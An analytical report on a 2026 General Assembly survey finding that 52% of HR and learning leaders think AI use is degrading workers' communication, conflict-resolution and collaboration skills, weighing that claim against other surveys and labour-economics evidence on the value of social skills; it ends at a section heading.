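# The 2026 survey of HR and learning leaders on AI use and workers' soft skills

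## What the survey asked and what it found

In November 2026 General Assembly, a company that sells training in technology and AI, published a survey of 510 human resources (HR) and learning leaders at large firms in six countries. Of these leaders, 52% said that AI use is degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. News reports of the survey refer only to "AI", which in office work mostly means generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot that produces text, code or images on request. The worry is that people who use it to write to colleagues will get worse at dealing with colleagues themselves.

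Soft skills, which General Assembly also calls human skills, are the abilities people use to deal with others, such as explaining a decision, dividing up work or settling a quarrel. Learning and development (L&D) is the function in a company that plans and runs staff training. It is often part of HR, and many of its leaders have other HR duties too.

### The sponsor and the respondents

General Assembly was founded in 2011 to open technology jobs to more people. It is now part of the staffing business LHH, which is part of The Adecco Group, according to General Assembly's 2025 press release *Corporate Leaders Are Increasingly Upskilling for AI, but Major Skills Gaps Remain*. In February 2026 it announced new AI training programmes for customers including large enterprises (General Assembly, 2026), so the leaders it surveyed are also the sort of people who buy its training.

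*AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on the trade news site IT Brief on 19 November 2026, is the fullest account of the results and includes the sample size and most of the percentages. The magazine Human Resources Director published a shorter account, *L&D leaders shift focus to skills erosion amid AI adoption* (Tilo, 2026), a day later.

Tilo calls the respondents L&D leaders, and so does Lagonsin in places, but most respondents probably had broader HR jobs. Half of the people in dedicated L&D roles named course completions as a top measure of success, compared with 32% of the HR leaders who also oversee training. Lagonsin puts the figure for all respondents at 36%. If those two groups make up the whole sample, roughly 22% of respondents, or about 110 people, were dedicated L&D leaders, though rounding in the percentages would allow anything from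 about 17% to 27%. So the 52% is mainly the view of HR executives who have training among their responsibilities and are further removed from it than "L&D leaders" suggests.

### The findings on skills

Five of the results that Lagonsin reports bear on soft skills or on the pressure to teach AI.

| Share of leaders | Roughly how many of the 510 | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 265 | AI use is degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration |
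| 41% | 209 | One of their biggest challenges in the coming year will be making sure that employees keep or develop critical thinking, communication and other soft skills despite using AI |
| 83% | 423 | Human skills are becoming more valued in their organisation |
| 59% | 301 | They expect demand for soft skills training to rise |
| 64% | 326 | Their teams are under pressure to deliver AI training across the workforce |

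Maintaining soft skills was the challenge leaders named most often for the year ahead, at 41%, compared with 33% for closing the AI skills gap. Lagonsin gives the second most common challenge as tying training to business results, at 35%. Leaders could evidently name more than one.

The 52% and the 41% come from different questions. The 52% said that AI use is already degrading soft skills, while the 41% named keeping those skills among their biggest challenges for 2027. Tilo more or less merges the two when it reports that protecting "degrading human skills" is among the top challenges leaders foresee for 2027. But a leader can make soft skills a priority in order to prevent a decline that has not begun. And if everyone answered both questions, at least 11% of the sample, more than fifty people, said that AI use is degrading soft skills but did not count keeping them among their biggest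 challenges. Perhaps they thought the damage was slight or had bigger problems, but the published percentages don't show why.

The same calculation applies to the 83% who said their own organisation values soft skills more than it used to. At least 35% of the leaders must have said both this and that AI use degrades those skills. These answers are compatible. A company may value good communicators more because it has fewer of them, or because software has taken over other parts of the job and talking to people is a larger share of what remains. Either explanation could account for the 83%, so it is weak evidence of a decline. The 59% figure for leaders who expect more demand for soft skills training is similarly weak evidence, since firms also buy training in things their staff already do well.

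Of the leaders surveyed, 64% are under pressure to get the whole workforce trained in AI, and at least 16% are both under that pressure and convinced that AI use is harming soft skills. Daniele Grassi, General Assembly's chief executive, similarly described the job as building AI skills for particular roles while making sure that human skills do not erode.

Neither news report breaks down the other 48%, who may have seen no effect, seen an improvement, or had no opinion. If, say, 40% of respondents saw an improvement, the profession would be divided, but if that 40% were unsure, those with a view would be closer to a consensus.

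### A skill, a piece of work and an opinion

Suppose a worker has to write to a colleague who missed a deadline and left her to explain it to a client. She is angry but has to keep working with him, and she has put off the email for two days. She finally gives the facts to an AI tool, asks for something firm but friendly, changes a few words of the draft and sends it.

We can ask how good the email is, how good an email she could have written alone, and how well her manager thinks she handles this sort of thing. The answers may differ. The email may be much better than anything she would have written in that mood, while her own ability stays the same, or declines over a year in which she never writes such an email herself. Her manager, who gets a copy, may think she has become more tactful. If he knows that AI wrote the draft, he may instead decide that she can no longer cope without it,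 and he could be wrong about that too, because nobody has asked her to try.

*TalentLMS warns AI is widening workplace learning debt* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey by TalentLMS, which sells training software. In the survey, 37% of employees said that AI tools had made them appear more competent at work than they are, and 29% said they had delivered work that they could not fully explain if asked how they did it. These are self-reports about work tasks in general, so they are not evidence that anyone's soft skills have declined. They do suggest that finished work has become a less reliable guide to ability.

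The skill erosion relevant to the General Assembly finding is a decline in what a person can do without help, which is separate from any change in the work they hand in. A worker's ability to write emails may decline even if her emails improve because AI drafts them. If her emails get worse because she has started sending the drafts without reading them, the cause is carelessness and may be unrelated to her ability.

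The direct way to look for erosion is an unaided test, in which the worker does a task without AI and someone scores it by a fixed standard. For the email, a tester would give the worker a new dispute with a colleague, have her write about it without AI, and have someone who doesn't know who wrote the email mark it for clarity, fairness and tone. One such test measures only what she can do today. To find a fall, the tester also needs a score from before she started using AI. To attribute the fall to AI, the tester needs a comparison with similar people who used it less as well.

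General Assembly instead asked leaders for their opinion, which costs much less. The 52% is therefore a measure of opinion, as is any survey answer about whether skills have changed, whether it comes from the worker or someone else. It corresponds to the manager's opinion in the example, except that the manager reads the worker's emails. An HR executive at a large firm is answering for many employees, most of whom he or she has never worked with, and presumably relies on complaints, reports from line managers, and the news. The executive may still be right, because HR executives hear about conflicts from all over a company, which no single manager does.

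The answer also combines two judgements, that soft skills are getting worse and that AI use is the reason. A leader could be right that skills are declining but wrong about why. The result about human skills gaining value explicitly concerns the respondents' own organisations, but Lagonsin's account of the 52% does not make clear whether they were describing their own staff or working life in general, a view they could hold just from having read it somewhere.

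### AI use, AI training and critical thinking

IT Brief ran Lagonsin's article under a headline about AI *training* weakening human skills, but the text says that leaders blamed AI *use*. A manager who saw only the headline might cut courses that teach staff how to work with the tools. Nothing in the reported results supports doing so. Neither article gives a figure showing that leaders think AI courses harm soft skills, and Grassi advises combining AI training with soft-skills training. Training could weaken skills indirectly by increasing AI use, but the leaders did not argue this in any answer that the articles report, and well-trained staff might also rely on the tools less blindly.

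Critical thinking causes a quieter muddle. It is in the 41% result, where leaders spoke of keeping "critical thinking, communication and other soft skills". It is missing from the skills listed with the 52%, which are communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. ("Such as" in Lagonsin's sentence leaves room for others, so critical thinking may have been somewhere in the original question.)

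General Assembly doesn't use a fixed list of soft skills, and only communication appears every time. Fortune (2024) described one of its earlier reports, on how ready entry-level workers are for their jobs, in which managers found communication, collaboration and adaptability lacking. Its chief learning officer, Jeffrey Bergin, has also complained of young workers who lack soft skills, which the newsletter of Whiteboard Advisors, a consultancy, listed as communication, critical thinking and problem solving.

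A loose list of skills becomes a problem when someone wants to check the leaders' opinion against other evidence. A person can think critically alone, about a spreadsheet or a contract, but resolving conflict involves other people. An experiment in which people who use AI check facts less carefully would be relevant to the 41% result, but it would reveal very little about whether those people have become worse at calming an angry colleague. It therefore seems safest to treat the 52% as a claim about dealing with other people, and critical thinking as a related but separate question.

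### What is missing from the news reports

The most serious gap is that neither Lagonsin nor Tilo gives the exact wording of the question behind the 52%, or the answers leaders could choose from. General Assembly might have asked leaders whether they agreed with a statement, had them tick all that applied on a list of AI's effects, or had them choose between "degrading", "improving" and "no change". Each format could easily have produced a different percentage from the same 510 people. If leaders answered on a scale of agreement, it would also be useful to know how many of the 52% agreed strongly and how many only somewhat.

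The reports also leave out the names of the six countries, the survey dates, the number of employees that makes a firm "large", and how General Assembly found its respondents. The recruitment method affects how far the results can be generalised, since General Assembly's customers might answer differently from members of a commercial survey panel. Even a random sample of 510 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below half, and there is no indication that this sample was random.

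The company has been more forthcoming about other surveys, at least in its press releases. For a poll on how executives use AI, General Assembly's *Business Leaders Still Primarily Use AI for Simple Tasks* gives the date (8 April 2026), the countries (the US and the UK), the job ranks, and a minimum firm size of 100 employees. Such notes can change how readers interpret a result. In its 2025 release, General Assembly said it had surveyed 651 company leaders, on one day in October 2024 and another in September 2025. The 2026 note gives 380 respondents for 2024 and 271 for 2025, which add up to 651. So the 2025 results apparently come from 271 people rather than all 651.

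The accounts of the General Assembly survey do not specify how senior a "leader" had to be, so one could be the head of HR for an entire bank or somebody who runs one training team. D2L (2026), a maker of learning software that sells to the same market, described its respondents more precisely. It hired the polling firm Morning Consult in January 2026 to survey 546 HR leaders in the United States, and specified that each was a director or above with authority over decisions on HR, recruitment, training or performance management.

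## The case that AI use erodes soft skills

The best argument for the leaders' view is that people get worse at skills they stop using, and a worker who lets AI write a message or answer a question gives up a chance to practice. Consultants and analysts made this argument in 2026, though usually about thinking. The consultancy BCG (2026) calls human skills "a renewable asset that atrophies without use and grows with deliberate practice". The analyst firm HFS Research writes that "judgment weakens when it is no longer required", and that employers now ask people to review and approve AI output instead of thinking.

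Applied to soft skills, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep up their soft skills by using them.
2. AI takes over some of the occasions on which workers used them, such as drafting a message, asking for help or preparing for a hard conversation.
3. Nothing replaces those occasions.
4. So workers' soft skills decline.

The argument gets stronger as AI tools improve, because a worker has less reason to write a delicate email herself when the software does it well.

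### What each premise needs

The first premise requires that adults who already have a skill lose it when they use it less, and lose enough of it within a few years for someone to notice. That is a stronger claim than the widely accepted one that practice helps people learn. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even its earliest users have had only about four years to get worse. Some abilities, such as speaking a foreign language, fade in that time, while others barely do. Soft skills probably include both kinds. Someone who hasn't given bad news for a year may put it clumsily, but she probably still remembers that people hate hearing it in front of others.

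According to BCG, people build judgement by trying to solve a problem with incomplete information, making a decision, seeing what happens and revising their understanding of how things work. A hard conversation can follow the same steps. A worker who writes to a colleague about his missed deadline has to guess how he will react, choose a tone, read his reply and adjust. If she uses AI to choose the tone, his reply is mostly feedback on the AI's choice rather than hers. She could still learn by studying the draft, but after putting the email off for two days, she probably just wants to be done with it.

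The second premise holds only when AI does the part of the task that exercises the skill. In an email, that part is deciding what to say and how hard to push. A worker who makes those decisions herself and uses AI to correct her grammar loses practice only in grammar. If she asks for a "firm but friendly" email and sends the result, she leaves most of the diplomacy to the AI.

Asking for help is a better example than email. To ask a colleague, a worker has to admit that she doesn't know something, pick a moment when he isn't busy, explain the problem, and stay on good enough terms to ask again next week. With a chatbot, she only has to explain the problem. Some workers appear to be switching. Hale (2026), in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked*, describes employees swapping contact with colleagues for quick AI answers, and several leaders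 told BCG that their staff now go straight to AI for insight.

Still, workers would never have asked a colleague some of the questions they now ask AI. In TalentLMS's *Learning Debt Report 2026* (2026), an online survey of 1,200 full-time employees in the United States, 47% said they had stayed quiet about not knowing how to do something in their job. Of those, half said their employer expected them to work things out alone, and 49% said they didn't want to look incompetent. If one of these workers now asks a chatbot, she has lost no practice in asking people, because she wasn't asking them before, though she may feel less pressure to start.

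Preparing for a hard conversation is the weakest of the three examples. A worker who rehearses a pay request with a chatbot still has to make the request to her manager. She loses practice if she would otherwise have rehearsed with a friend, or if she ends up reciting a script. If she would otherwise have gone in unprepared, AI has given her extra practice.

The effect also depends on how much practice AI replaces. A team leader who has five awkward conversations a week and lets AI draft one follow-up email gets almost as much practice as before. Someone who works from home and deals with colleagues mainly in writing could lose most of her practice if AI drafts her messages. The loss may also be greatest for people who already struggle, since a worker who dreads conflict has the most reason to let AI handle it, and may dread it more after a year of doing so. TalentLMS found something similar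 for job skills in general. Employees who said they were falling behind on learning were more than twice as likely as those who had caught up to use AI for tasks they had no training in (52% against 24%). The 52% is a rough figure because only 8% of the sample, just under a hundred people, said they were falling behind. The difference also fits the simpler explanation that people who lack training need more help.

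The third premise depends on what workers and employers do next. A worker who asks her colleagues fewer questions but spends the time she saves in client meetings may end up with more practice than before. Employers could also provide practice deliberately, but the evidence suggests that few do. Only one in ten of the companies in BCG's research had a company-wide strategy or targeted projects against de-skilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. Mortgage Professional's *Is AI eroding critical thinking in the workplace?* (2026) reports that 80% of enterprises in an IBM study had a plan for retraining staff, but notes that such plans cover the new skills people need for AI tools, not the loss of old ones. This is consistent with the pressure to deliver AI training, which 64% of the General Assembly leaders described.

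Managers might fill the gap by coaching. In *The Human Impact of AI*, IBM's chief talent officer Nair (2026) describes another IBM study, in which only about a quarter of employees said their managers focused mainly on coaching and strategic judgement. Nair adds that the expectation that managers will do so should nearly double by 2028. If managers meet it, the third premise will be weaker in two years than it is now. Human Resources Director's *Skill decay* quotes two researchers who blame the way most organisations are adopting AI rather than AI itself. On their view, the third premise is true of most employers today but could stop being true of any employer that chose to act.

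If all three premises hold, soft skills decline, though by an unknown amount. The argument also predicts that heavy users will lose more skill than light users, and that skills AI takes over, such as tactful writing, will decline more than those workers still use themselves, such as noticing that someone has gone quiet in a meeting.

### Why juniors might lose most

Unlike a senior employee, a junior who hands her emails to AI hasn't yet learned to write them. Juniors also pick up much of what they know about dealing with people while asking about something else. Suppose a new analyst asks a senior colleague how to word a fee increase. The colleague suggests a sentence, then mentions that this client hates surprises and should get a phone call first. The analyst also sees how a busy person treats an interruption. A chatbot would quite possibly give her a better sentence, but she would never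 hear about the phone call because she didn't know to ask. The senior colleague would also lose practice at explaining things patiently to a beginner.

Fifty-three percent of leaders told BCG that junior staff were developing more slowly, making it one of the problems they raised most often. BCG attributes this to AI doing the research, drafting and debugging from which juniors used to learn. One leader expected entry-level staff to take on tasks that used to go to people with five to ten years' experience. Work at that level tends to involve dealing with clients and other people's mistakes, so juniors would need soft skills sooner while getting fewer chances to learn them. Mortgage Professional reports that Amit Das, who heads human resources at the Indian company Bennett Coleman, has warned of "the quiet erosion of the experiences through which people learn to think". Das was talking about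 thinking, but juniors who stop sitting down with seniors also lose the social side of those experiences.

Companies may be slow to help. Only 23% of the organisations in IBM's study were increasing entry-level hiring, according to Mortgage Professional. Executives also prioritised investment in experienced staff and first-line managers over early-career workers.

Strictly speaking, though, a junior who never learns to calm an angry client hasn't lost that skill, because she never had it. Between her first month and the end of her second year she might well have improved, only by less than she would have without AI. An executive comparing this year's recruits with those of 2019 could easily call the difference degradation. So the argument about juniors could be right, and could explain a good part of the 52%, even if no individual worker got worse.

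### Other surveys that report a decline

IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, ran a far larger survey than General Assembly's. Between April and June 2026, it worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,500 chief human resources officers and equivalent executives and, separately, 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries. It published the results in September as *Designing the Thinking Organization*.

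Its best-known result concerns 60% of the employees, and accounts differ on what those employees said. According to the company's announcement, IBM (2026), they "worry about skills erosion". According to THE Journal's *Study* (2026), they say that skill erosion "directly affects them", and according to Mortgage Professional, they say that AI is eroding their skills. The wording matters because a person can worry about losing a skill that is still intact. IBM also reports that three out of four of the worried employees said AI had already begun to erode at least some of their skills. That is 45% of all the employees, or nearly 4,000 people. This is the better figure to compare with General Assembly's, and it is still high. These employees were also describing themselves, and few people like to say that their own skills are eroding. Among the executives, 46% placed skills erosion among their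 top concerns.

BCG questioned a much smaller and more senior group, 70 top executives from several industries around the world, and interviewed a dozen other company leaders. Half of the 70 said they were already seeing de-skilling in their organisations, and more than 60% thought it would become a material threat within three to five years. BCG uses the term "distributed de-skilling" to mean that many people in an organisation lose skills at the same time. Several of the symptoms the executives named concern how people work together.

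| Symptom | Share of executives | Roughly how many of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development of junior staff | 53% | 37 |
| Less diversity of thinking | 49% | 34 |
| Fewer constructive debates | 43% | 30 |
| Less collaboration and teamwork | 34% | 24 |
| Less mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing | 33% | 23 |

Of the findings in these studies, the last three rows come closest to supporting General Assembly's leaders on collaboration, but they describe behaviour rather than skill. People who debate less may still argue well when they have to, and one executive attributed the lack of discussion to a rush to get everything done immediately. The table is therefore better evidence for the second premise, that workers have fewer occasions for practice, than for the conclusion that their skills have declined. Nearly 90% of the executives also cited overreliance on AI output, but only half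 had observed de-skilling, so some of them may have been reporting a risk rather than a decline in skills they had seen.

The 37% of employees who told TalentLMS that AI makes them appear more competent than they are provide weaker evidence of erosion, since they may not have lost any ability. TalentLMS attributes the gap to "learning debt", or learning that should have happened and didn't, and 41% of its respondents said their role had changed faster than their company could train them. But the survey also suggests why managers who see only finished emails might be slow to notice if soft skills were eroding. Half of the employees agreed that AI helps them finish tasks even when they don't understand the process, and 28% said their manager doesn't know how often they struggle with the skills their job requires.

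### Whether the worry is really about thinking

The leaders General Assembly surveyed were worried about communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. In IBM's study, however, critical thinking was the skill employees most often reported as declining, though IBM's headline findings contain no figure for communication or collaboration. The executives in BCG's study rated judgement and decision making as the skill most at risk, in a group that also included problem framing, creative thinking and analysis. They rated empathy, active listening, leadership and social influence as relatively safe. BCG says these skills depend on human relationships and emotional attunement, which AI cannot replace, and concludes that they are "for now, more durable".

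This does not strictly contradict the 52%, because a manager could remain a good listener while getting worse at writing to people. But resolving a conflict takes a lot of listening and some empathy, so if those skills are holding up, it is hard to see why conflict resolution would be among the first to decline.

But BCG's reason for optimism doesn't rebut the lost-practice argument. A worker who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague loses that contact whether or not the chatbot is good at empathy, because she went to it for an answer. BCG says in the same study that AI is "quietly displacing" mentoring relationships and that human skills atrophy without use, which suggests that empathy at work should weaken too. BCG could reply that it would weaken slowly because people also practise it with family and friends, which seems fair.

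Worry about AI's effect on thinking may have spread to social skills because the same terms are used for both. Fortune (2025) reported that an IBM executive, Justina Nixon-Saintil, uses "power skills" or "soft skills" for the ability to apply human oversight to what an algorithm produces, which a person can do alone. Moody (2026), in *Is AI killing worker cognition?*, collected surveys in which employees said that AI had worsened their critical thinking and judgement or even made them less intelligent, and introduced the surveys as showing effects on both cognition and "human skills". An HR executive who had read such coverage might well have had critical thinking in mind when General Assembly asked about soft skills. That is less likely if the question listed communication, conflict resolution and collaboration, as Lagonsin's summary suggests it may have.

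Workers as well as HR departments worry about AI's effect on social skills. *There's a new 'dominant anxiety' rising from AI use* (Tilo, 2026) describes research by the Acceleration Community of Companies in which 60% of employees were worried about their social skills. But 62% were worried about their attention, 63% about their memory, and 66% each about their writing, creativity and "life competence". These figures are within six points of one another, even though AI would have to affect such different abilities in very different ways. Most workers in the same research also said that AI makes them smarter and more creative. The most likely explanation is that workers feel a general unease about depending on AI and apply it to whichever ability they are asked about. Tilo gives no sample size, so the small differences between the figures may mean nothing.

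Some of the 52% probably comes from the same unease. One good reason to extend that unease to soft skills is that dealing with people takes judgement. Someone settling a quarrel has to work out what each side really wants and when to leave a remark unanswered. If AI use weakens judgement in general, soft skills could suffer even among workers who talk to their colleagues as much as before. But that would require judgement to be a single ability, and most offices have somebody who is shrewd about contracts but bad at dealing with colleagues.

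## The case that soft skills hold up or improve

The argument for erosion holds only if nothing replaces the practice AI takes away. There are three independent reasons to doubt that. AI output may give people more to discuss. Workers may learn from the messages AI writes for them. And employers may pay more for social skills as software takes over technical work, which would give people a reason to maintain those skills. Most of the evidence concerns the third reason, because economists were studying pay for social skills long before ChatGPT.

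### AI output gives people more to discuss

Suppose an analyst used to spend four days building a pricing model and one day persuading the sales team to use it. With AI, she builds the model in half a day. Persuading the sales team is no easier, and may be harder because she now has to defend a model that she didn't build line by line herself. Persuasion now takes two-thirds of her time on the project, up from a fifth. If she fills the days she saved with more projects like this one, she will get far more practice at dealing with people.

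Bardak (2026) makes this argument in *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI*, written for the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, with contributions from the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and other public bodies. Bardak expects that workers will have to explain AI-driven decisions to clients and supervisors, and that some will spend the time AI saves them on other people. For example, a teacher who drafts lesson plans faster can do more one-to-one mentoring, and a nurse can spend longer explaining a treatment.

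Business executives say similar things. Senior Executive's *How AI Is Redefining Team Dynamics and Collaboration* quotes Sarah Choudhary, chief executive of Ice Innovations, who expects people to spend "less time dividing work and more time deciding which outputs deserve trust". Her prediction is plausible, although she has a commercial interest in AI. But workers can often decide what to trust without talking to anyone, for instance by checking a summary of a contract against the contract itself. They mainly need to discuss AI output when someone else has the knowledge they lack or has to agree to the result. Even then, an analyst who needs to explain a result to the sales team could have AI write the explanation.

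Some of the extra contact may also be unwelcome. Bardak describes "workslop", AI-generated material that looks professional but lacks context, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it. Raising the problem with the sender could give the recipient practice in conflict resolution, but she may prefer to fix the document quietly herself. Workplace records are better evidence than reasoning about whether AI users deal with colleagues more or less.

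### Workers may learn from what AI writes

The worker described earlier, who put off writing to a colleague who had missed a deadline, might get an AI draft that begins with what happened, describes the effect on the client without accusing anyone, and asks what would help next time. If her own managers never wrote like that, it may be the first good example she has seen. She can ask for a firmer version and compare the two, or ask why the draft leaves out her complaint about last year, even at six in the evening, when few colleagues would have the patience to help.

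If a worker learns from the AI's draft, it is a mistake to count every AI-written email as lost practice. Practice without feedback can also entrench bad habits, such as years of writing sarcastic emails. The workers with the most to gain from AI drafts would be those whose colleagues dislike their messages but never tell them why.

IBM's chief impact officer, Justina Nixon-Saintil, gives students a general version of this advice in an interview for *Can't get a job?* (Lichtenberg, 2025). She says they should use AI as a tutor or to go deeper into a topic, but not to produce all of their output. IBM sells AI and runs a training programme, so it benefits if people believe that AI use and learning go together. Her advice also requires the student to do some of the work. Even a worker who studies the AI's draft may pick up good wording without learning when to raise a problem or whether to do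 so in front of others. Only a test without AI would show how much the worker had learned.

### Deming's account of why social skills pay

The argument about pay draws most on the work of David Deming, a labour economist and the dean of Harvard College. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Deming applies it to colleagues, who gain by "trading tasks". In a simple example from the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming* (2025), a writer and a data analyst produce an article together, and each does the part they are relatively better at.

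Trading tasks has a cost, because the two have to agree on who does what, brief each other and fit the parts together, and they lose something to misunderstandings along the way. In Deming's model, social skills are whatever reduces this cost. Each worker has a level of social skill between 0 and 1, and the two levels multiplied together give S, the fraction of the value that survives a trade. A second quantity, θ, measures how much the two workers' relative strengths vary from task to task. The share of tasks that both workers do for themselves, instead of trading, is then

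−ln(S) / θ

Deming illustrates this with S at two-thirds, which means that a third of the value is lost in each trade. If θ is 1, the workers keep about 41% of tasks to themselves. If θ is 2, meaning their strengths differ more, they keep only about 20%. Better social skills have a similar effect. If θ is 1 and S rises from two-thirds to nine-tenths, the share of tasks they keep falls from 41% to about 11%.

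So social skills are worth more in varied jobs, where people's strengths differ from task to task. They are also worth more to people who are good at the rest of the job, because they have more to trade. But the model counts communication as time taken from production, so if two people produce the same amount, the one who spends longer in meetings has the *lower* social skill. The analyst who now spends two-thirds of her time on persuasion is getting practice, but on Deming's account those hours don't show that she is good at it.

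Deming tested these ideas on American data. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all jobs, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs that required a lot of both, compared with about 6% in those that required a lot of mathematics but less interaction. Deming also compared two generations of workers at ages 25 to 33.

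| Difference associated with one standard deviation more skill | Late 1980s and 1990s | 2004 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill: hourly pay of full-time workers | 2.0% higher | 3.7% higher |
| Social skill: chance of working full time | 0.7 points higher | 3.0 points higher |
| Cognitive skill: hourly pay of full-time workers | 20.3% higher | 15.1% higher |

The return to social skill nearly doubled, although the return to cognitive skill was still about four times as large. For this comparison, Deming had to measure social skill by how sociable or extroverted people said they were, and outgoing people can still be bad at resolving conflict. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) used the same surveys and found that returns grew mostly among college-educated workers. That group presumably includes much of the office staff at the large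 firms General Assembly surveyed.

A more serious difficulty is that Deming's data end ten years before ChatGPT. The 2017 paper attributed the trend partly to computers still being very poor at simulating human interaction, but a chatbot can now write a tactful email. AI could also reduce θ by evening out workers' strengths. A worker who used to give the charts to a colleague because she was bad at making them can now get decent charts from software, so she has less reason to trade. If θ fell from 2 to 1, the untraded share in Deming's illustration would go back up from 20% to 41%, and social skills would be worth less. But AI would also make both workers more productive, which would raise the value of the trades they still make. The model alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

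Deming expects the value of social skills to keep rising. In the Kenan Institute interview, he compares AI to a teammate who is "good at everything but truly expert in nothing", so he thinks people should still specialise and work with others. In *Management skills are real and measurable*, notes for a 2026 podcast episode, he adds that if software takes over most of a production process and one human step remains, that step becomes more valuable. It might be earning a client's trust or making the sale. Deming concedes that nobody knows what will happen to wages, and the episode ends with the question of what happens if AI gets good at social interaction too.

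In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), the career-advice writer Benjamin Todd argues more generally that AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. This is probably right, but it implies different things for different soft skills. Tactful writing may lose value because AI can already do a good deal of it, while meeting clients in person may gain value because AI cannot yet do that.

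### What employers ask for and pay for in the AI era

The most detailed evidence comes from job advertisements. Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, analysed about 30 million ads from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand between 2018 and 2024. They counted a job as an AI role if the ad listed at least one AI skill. Among roughly 10 million American ads, those for AI roles were more likely to mention working with others, resilience and analytical thinking, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as experience, education and industry.

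Their results on pay are much weaker. AI roles that called for resilience offered about 5% more, but Mäkelä and colleagues could not confidently detect a premium for teamwork or for any of the other skills they expected to complement AI. In management and in business and finance, AI roles that mentioned working with others offered higher salaries. That comparison doesn't control for other factors, so it may only show that senior jobs pay more and involve more people.

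Many workers who use AI to draft emails are not in "AI roles" by this definition, so the results for other jobs may be more relevant to them. Companies with more AI roles also asked for complementary skills more often when hiring for other jobs. But in the United States they asked less often for skills that AI might replace, and most of that fall was in customer service. This counts against the view that AI raises demand for soft skills across the board, because calming an angry customer is a clear case of conflict resolution. Mäkelä and colleagues also note that companies that hire for AI may simply need different skills from other companies.

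Official bodies mostly report rising demand. Bardak cites an OECD analysis of job ads in ten countries, in which demand for socio-emotional skills rose in all of them. But the ads stop in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT came out. Bardak also cites an OECD survey of employers that use software to assign or monitor work. American respondents reported high demand for social skills, but European managers reported a sizeable decline in the need for them.

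More recent studies of job ads add less evidence than their dates suggest. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis*, collected over 150,000 English-language ads from 2018 to 2025 and forecast sustained growth in mentions of both AI skills and soft skills, but only through 2025. They drew the ads from twelve public datasets and one online feed, and a change in that mix could look like a change in demand. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses figures from the jobs-data firm Lightcast in *humans are the loop* to report that eight of the ten skills employers most often request in AI-related ads are non-technical, including communication and management. The same article reports that business operations roles average $90,000 a year, or $120,000 with one AI skill, but this is not evidence of a pay premium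 for communication.

Lichtenberg quotes Kelly Monahan of the Upwork Research Institute, who saw "human skills coming into premium", but gives no figure for the size of that premium. Upwork earns money when companies hire freelancers through its marketplace.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out a limitation that all the studies of job ads share, which is that ads record what employers say they want when hiring and do not directly measure the work people then do. Bardak adds that employers tend to emphasize attractive features such as teamwork and play down monotony. There is fairly good evidence that employers ask for social skills in jobs that involve AI, but little evidence so far that they pay more for them. The clearest pay premium is for resilience, which does not have to involve other people.

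### Why rising demand is compatible with erosion

Even if employers did pay more, that would not show that workers had kept their skills. A company with ten people who can handle an angry client might raise their pay because it now needs fifteen, or because three of the ten have let AI write their replies for so long that they can no longer manage alone. For the same reason, General Assembly's finding that 83% of respondents said human skills are becoming more valued is consistent with both views.

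Job ads are ambiguous in the same way. Bardak notes that employers often leave basic digital skills out of their ads because they assume that everybody has them. Employers might similarly start asking for "good communicators" only when they can no longer assume that applicants have this skill, so more mentions could even be a sign that it is eroding. Bardak also says that employers in many studies name collaboration and communication as major skill gaps. HR Dive reports that 42% of workers in General Assembly's 2025 survey blamed a lack of soft skills for entry-level staff being unprepared.

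But employers were saying this long before generative AI. Deming cites surveys from 2006 and 2009 in which they listed teamwork, collaboration and oral communication among the most valuable and hardest-to-find qualities in workers. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites studies from Malaysia in 2015 and Italy in 2020 in which hiring managers prioritized communication and teamwork. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect a decades-old trend that has little to do with AI.

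Telling growing demand for a skill from shrinking supply requires knowing both how much of the skill there is and what it is worth. Deming's figures show that pay and the number of jobs both grew in socially demanding work between 1980 and 2012. This points to growing demand, because a shortage alone would have raised pay but left fewer people doing such work. Researchers can also measure the supply of such qualities directly. Autor (2026), in the MIT course slides *14.662 Spring 2026 Lectures Slides 6 Dimensions of Skill*, lists a rising supply of economically valuable personality traits in Finland and a rising premium for social skills in Sweden. General Assembly's survey has no comparable data.

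### Whether higher pay would lead people to build the skills

The argument about pay also depends on workers or employers responding to higher demand by investing in social skills. Workers will invest only if they expect a reward, and the market may not provide one. In the 2026 podcast notes, Deming describes a South American retail chain where a good store manager added between $180,000 and $240,000 a year in profit and received a small fraction of it. The test that identified good managers there measured economic decision-making rather than tact, but an employer could underpay for tact just as easily.

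For employers, the problem is that an employee who learns to handle conflict can take the skill to a competitor. Deming told the Kenan Institute that companies should pay for training in skills specific to them, while the education system should teach general skills, including soft ones. Companies that agree may value soft skills highly but still leave someone else to teach them. HR Dive reported that most leaders in General Assembly's 2025 survey said training was mainly the workers' own responsibility.

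It is also unclear how much adults can improve their social skills. In a 2017 paper, Deming takes no position on whether education can change these skills, but speculates that people may learn them early in life. Bardak similarly reports that pre-school education has proved the most effective way to develop them, but cites some evidence that people can build them later too. If social skills form mostly in childhood, higher pay will not lead many more adults to develop them, but a few years of letting AI write difficult emails might not do much harm either.

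## Whether leaders' opinions show a real decline

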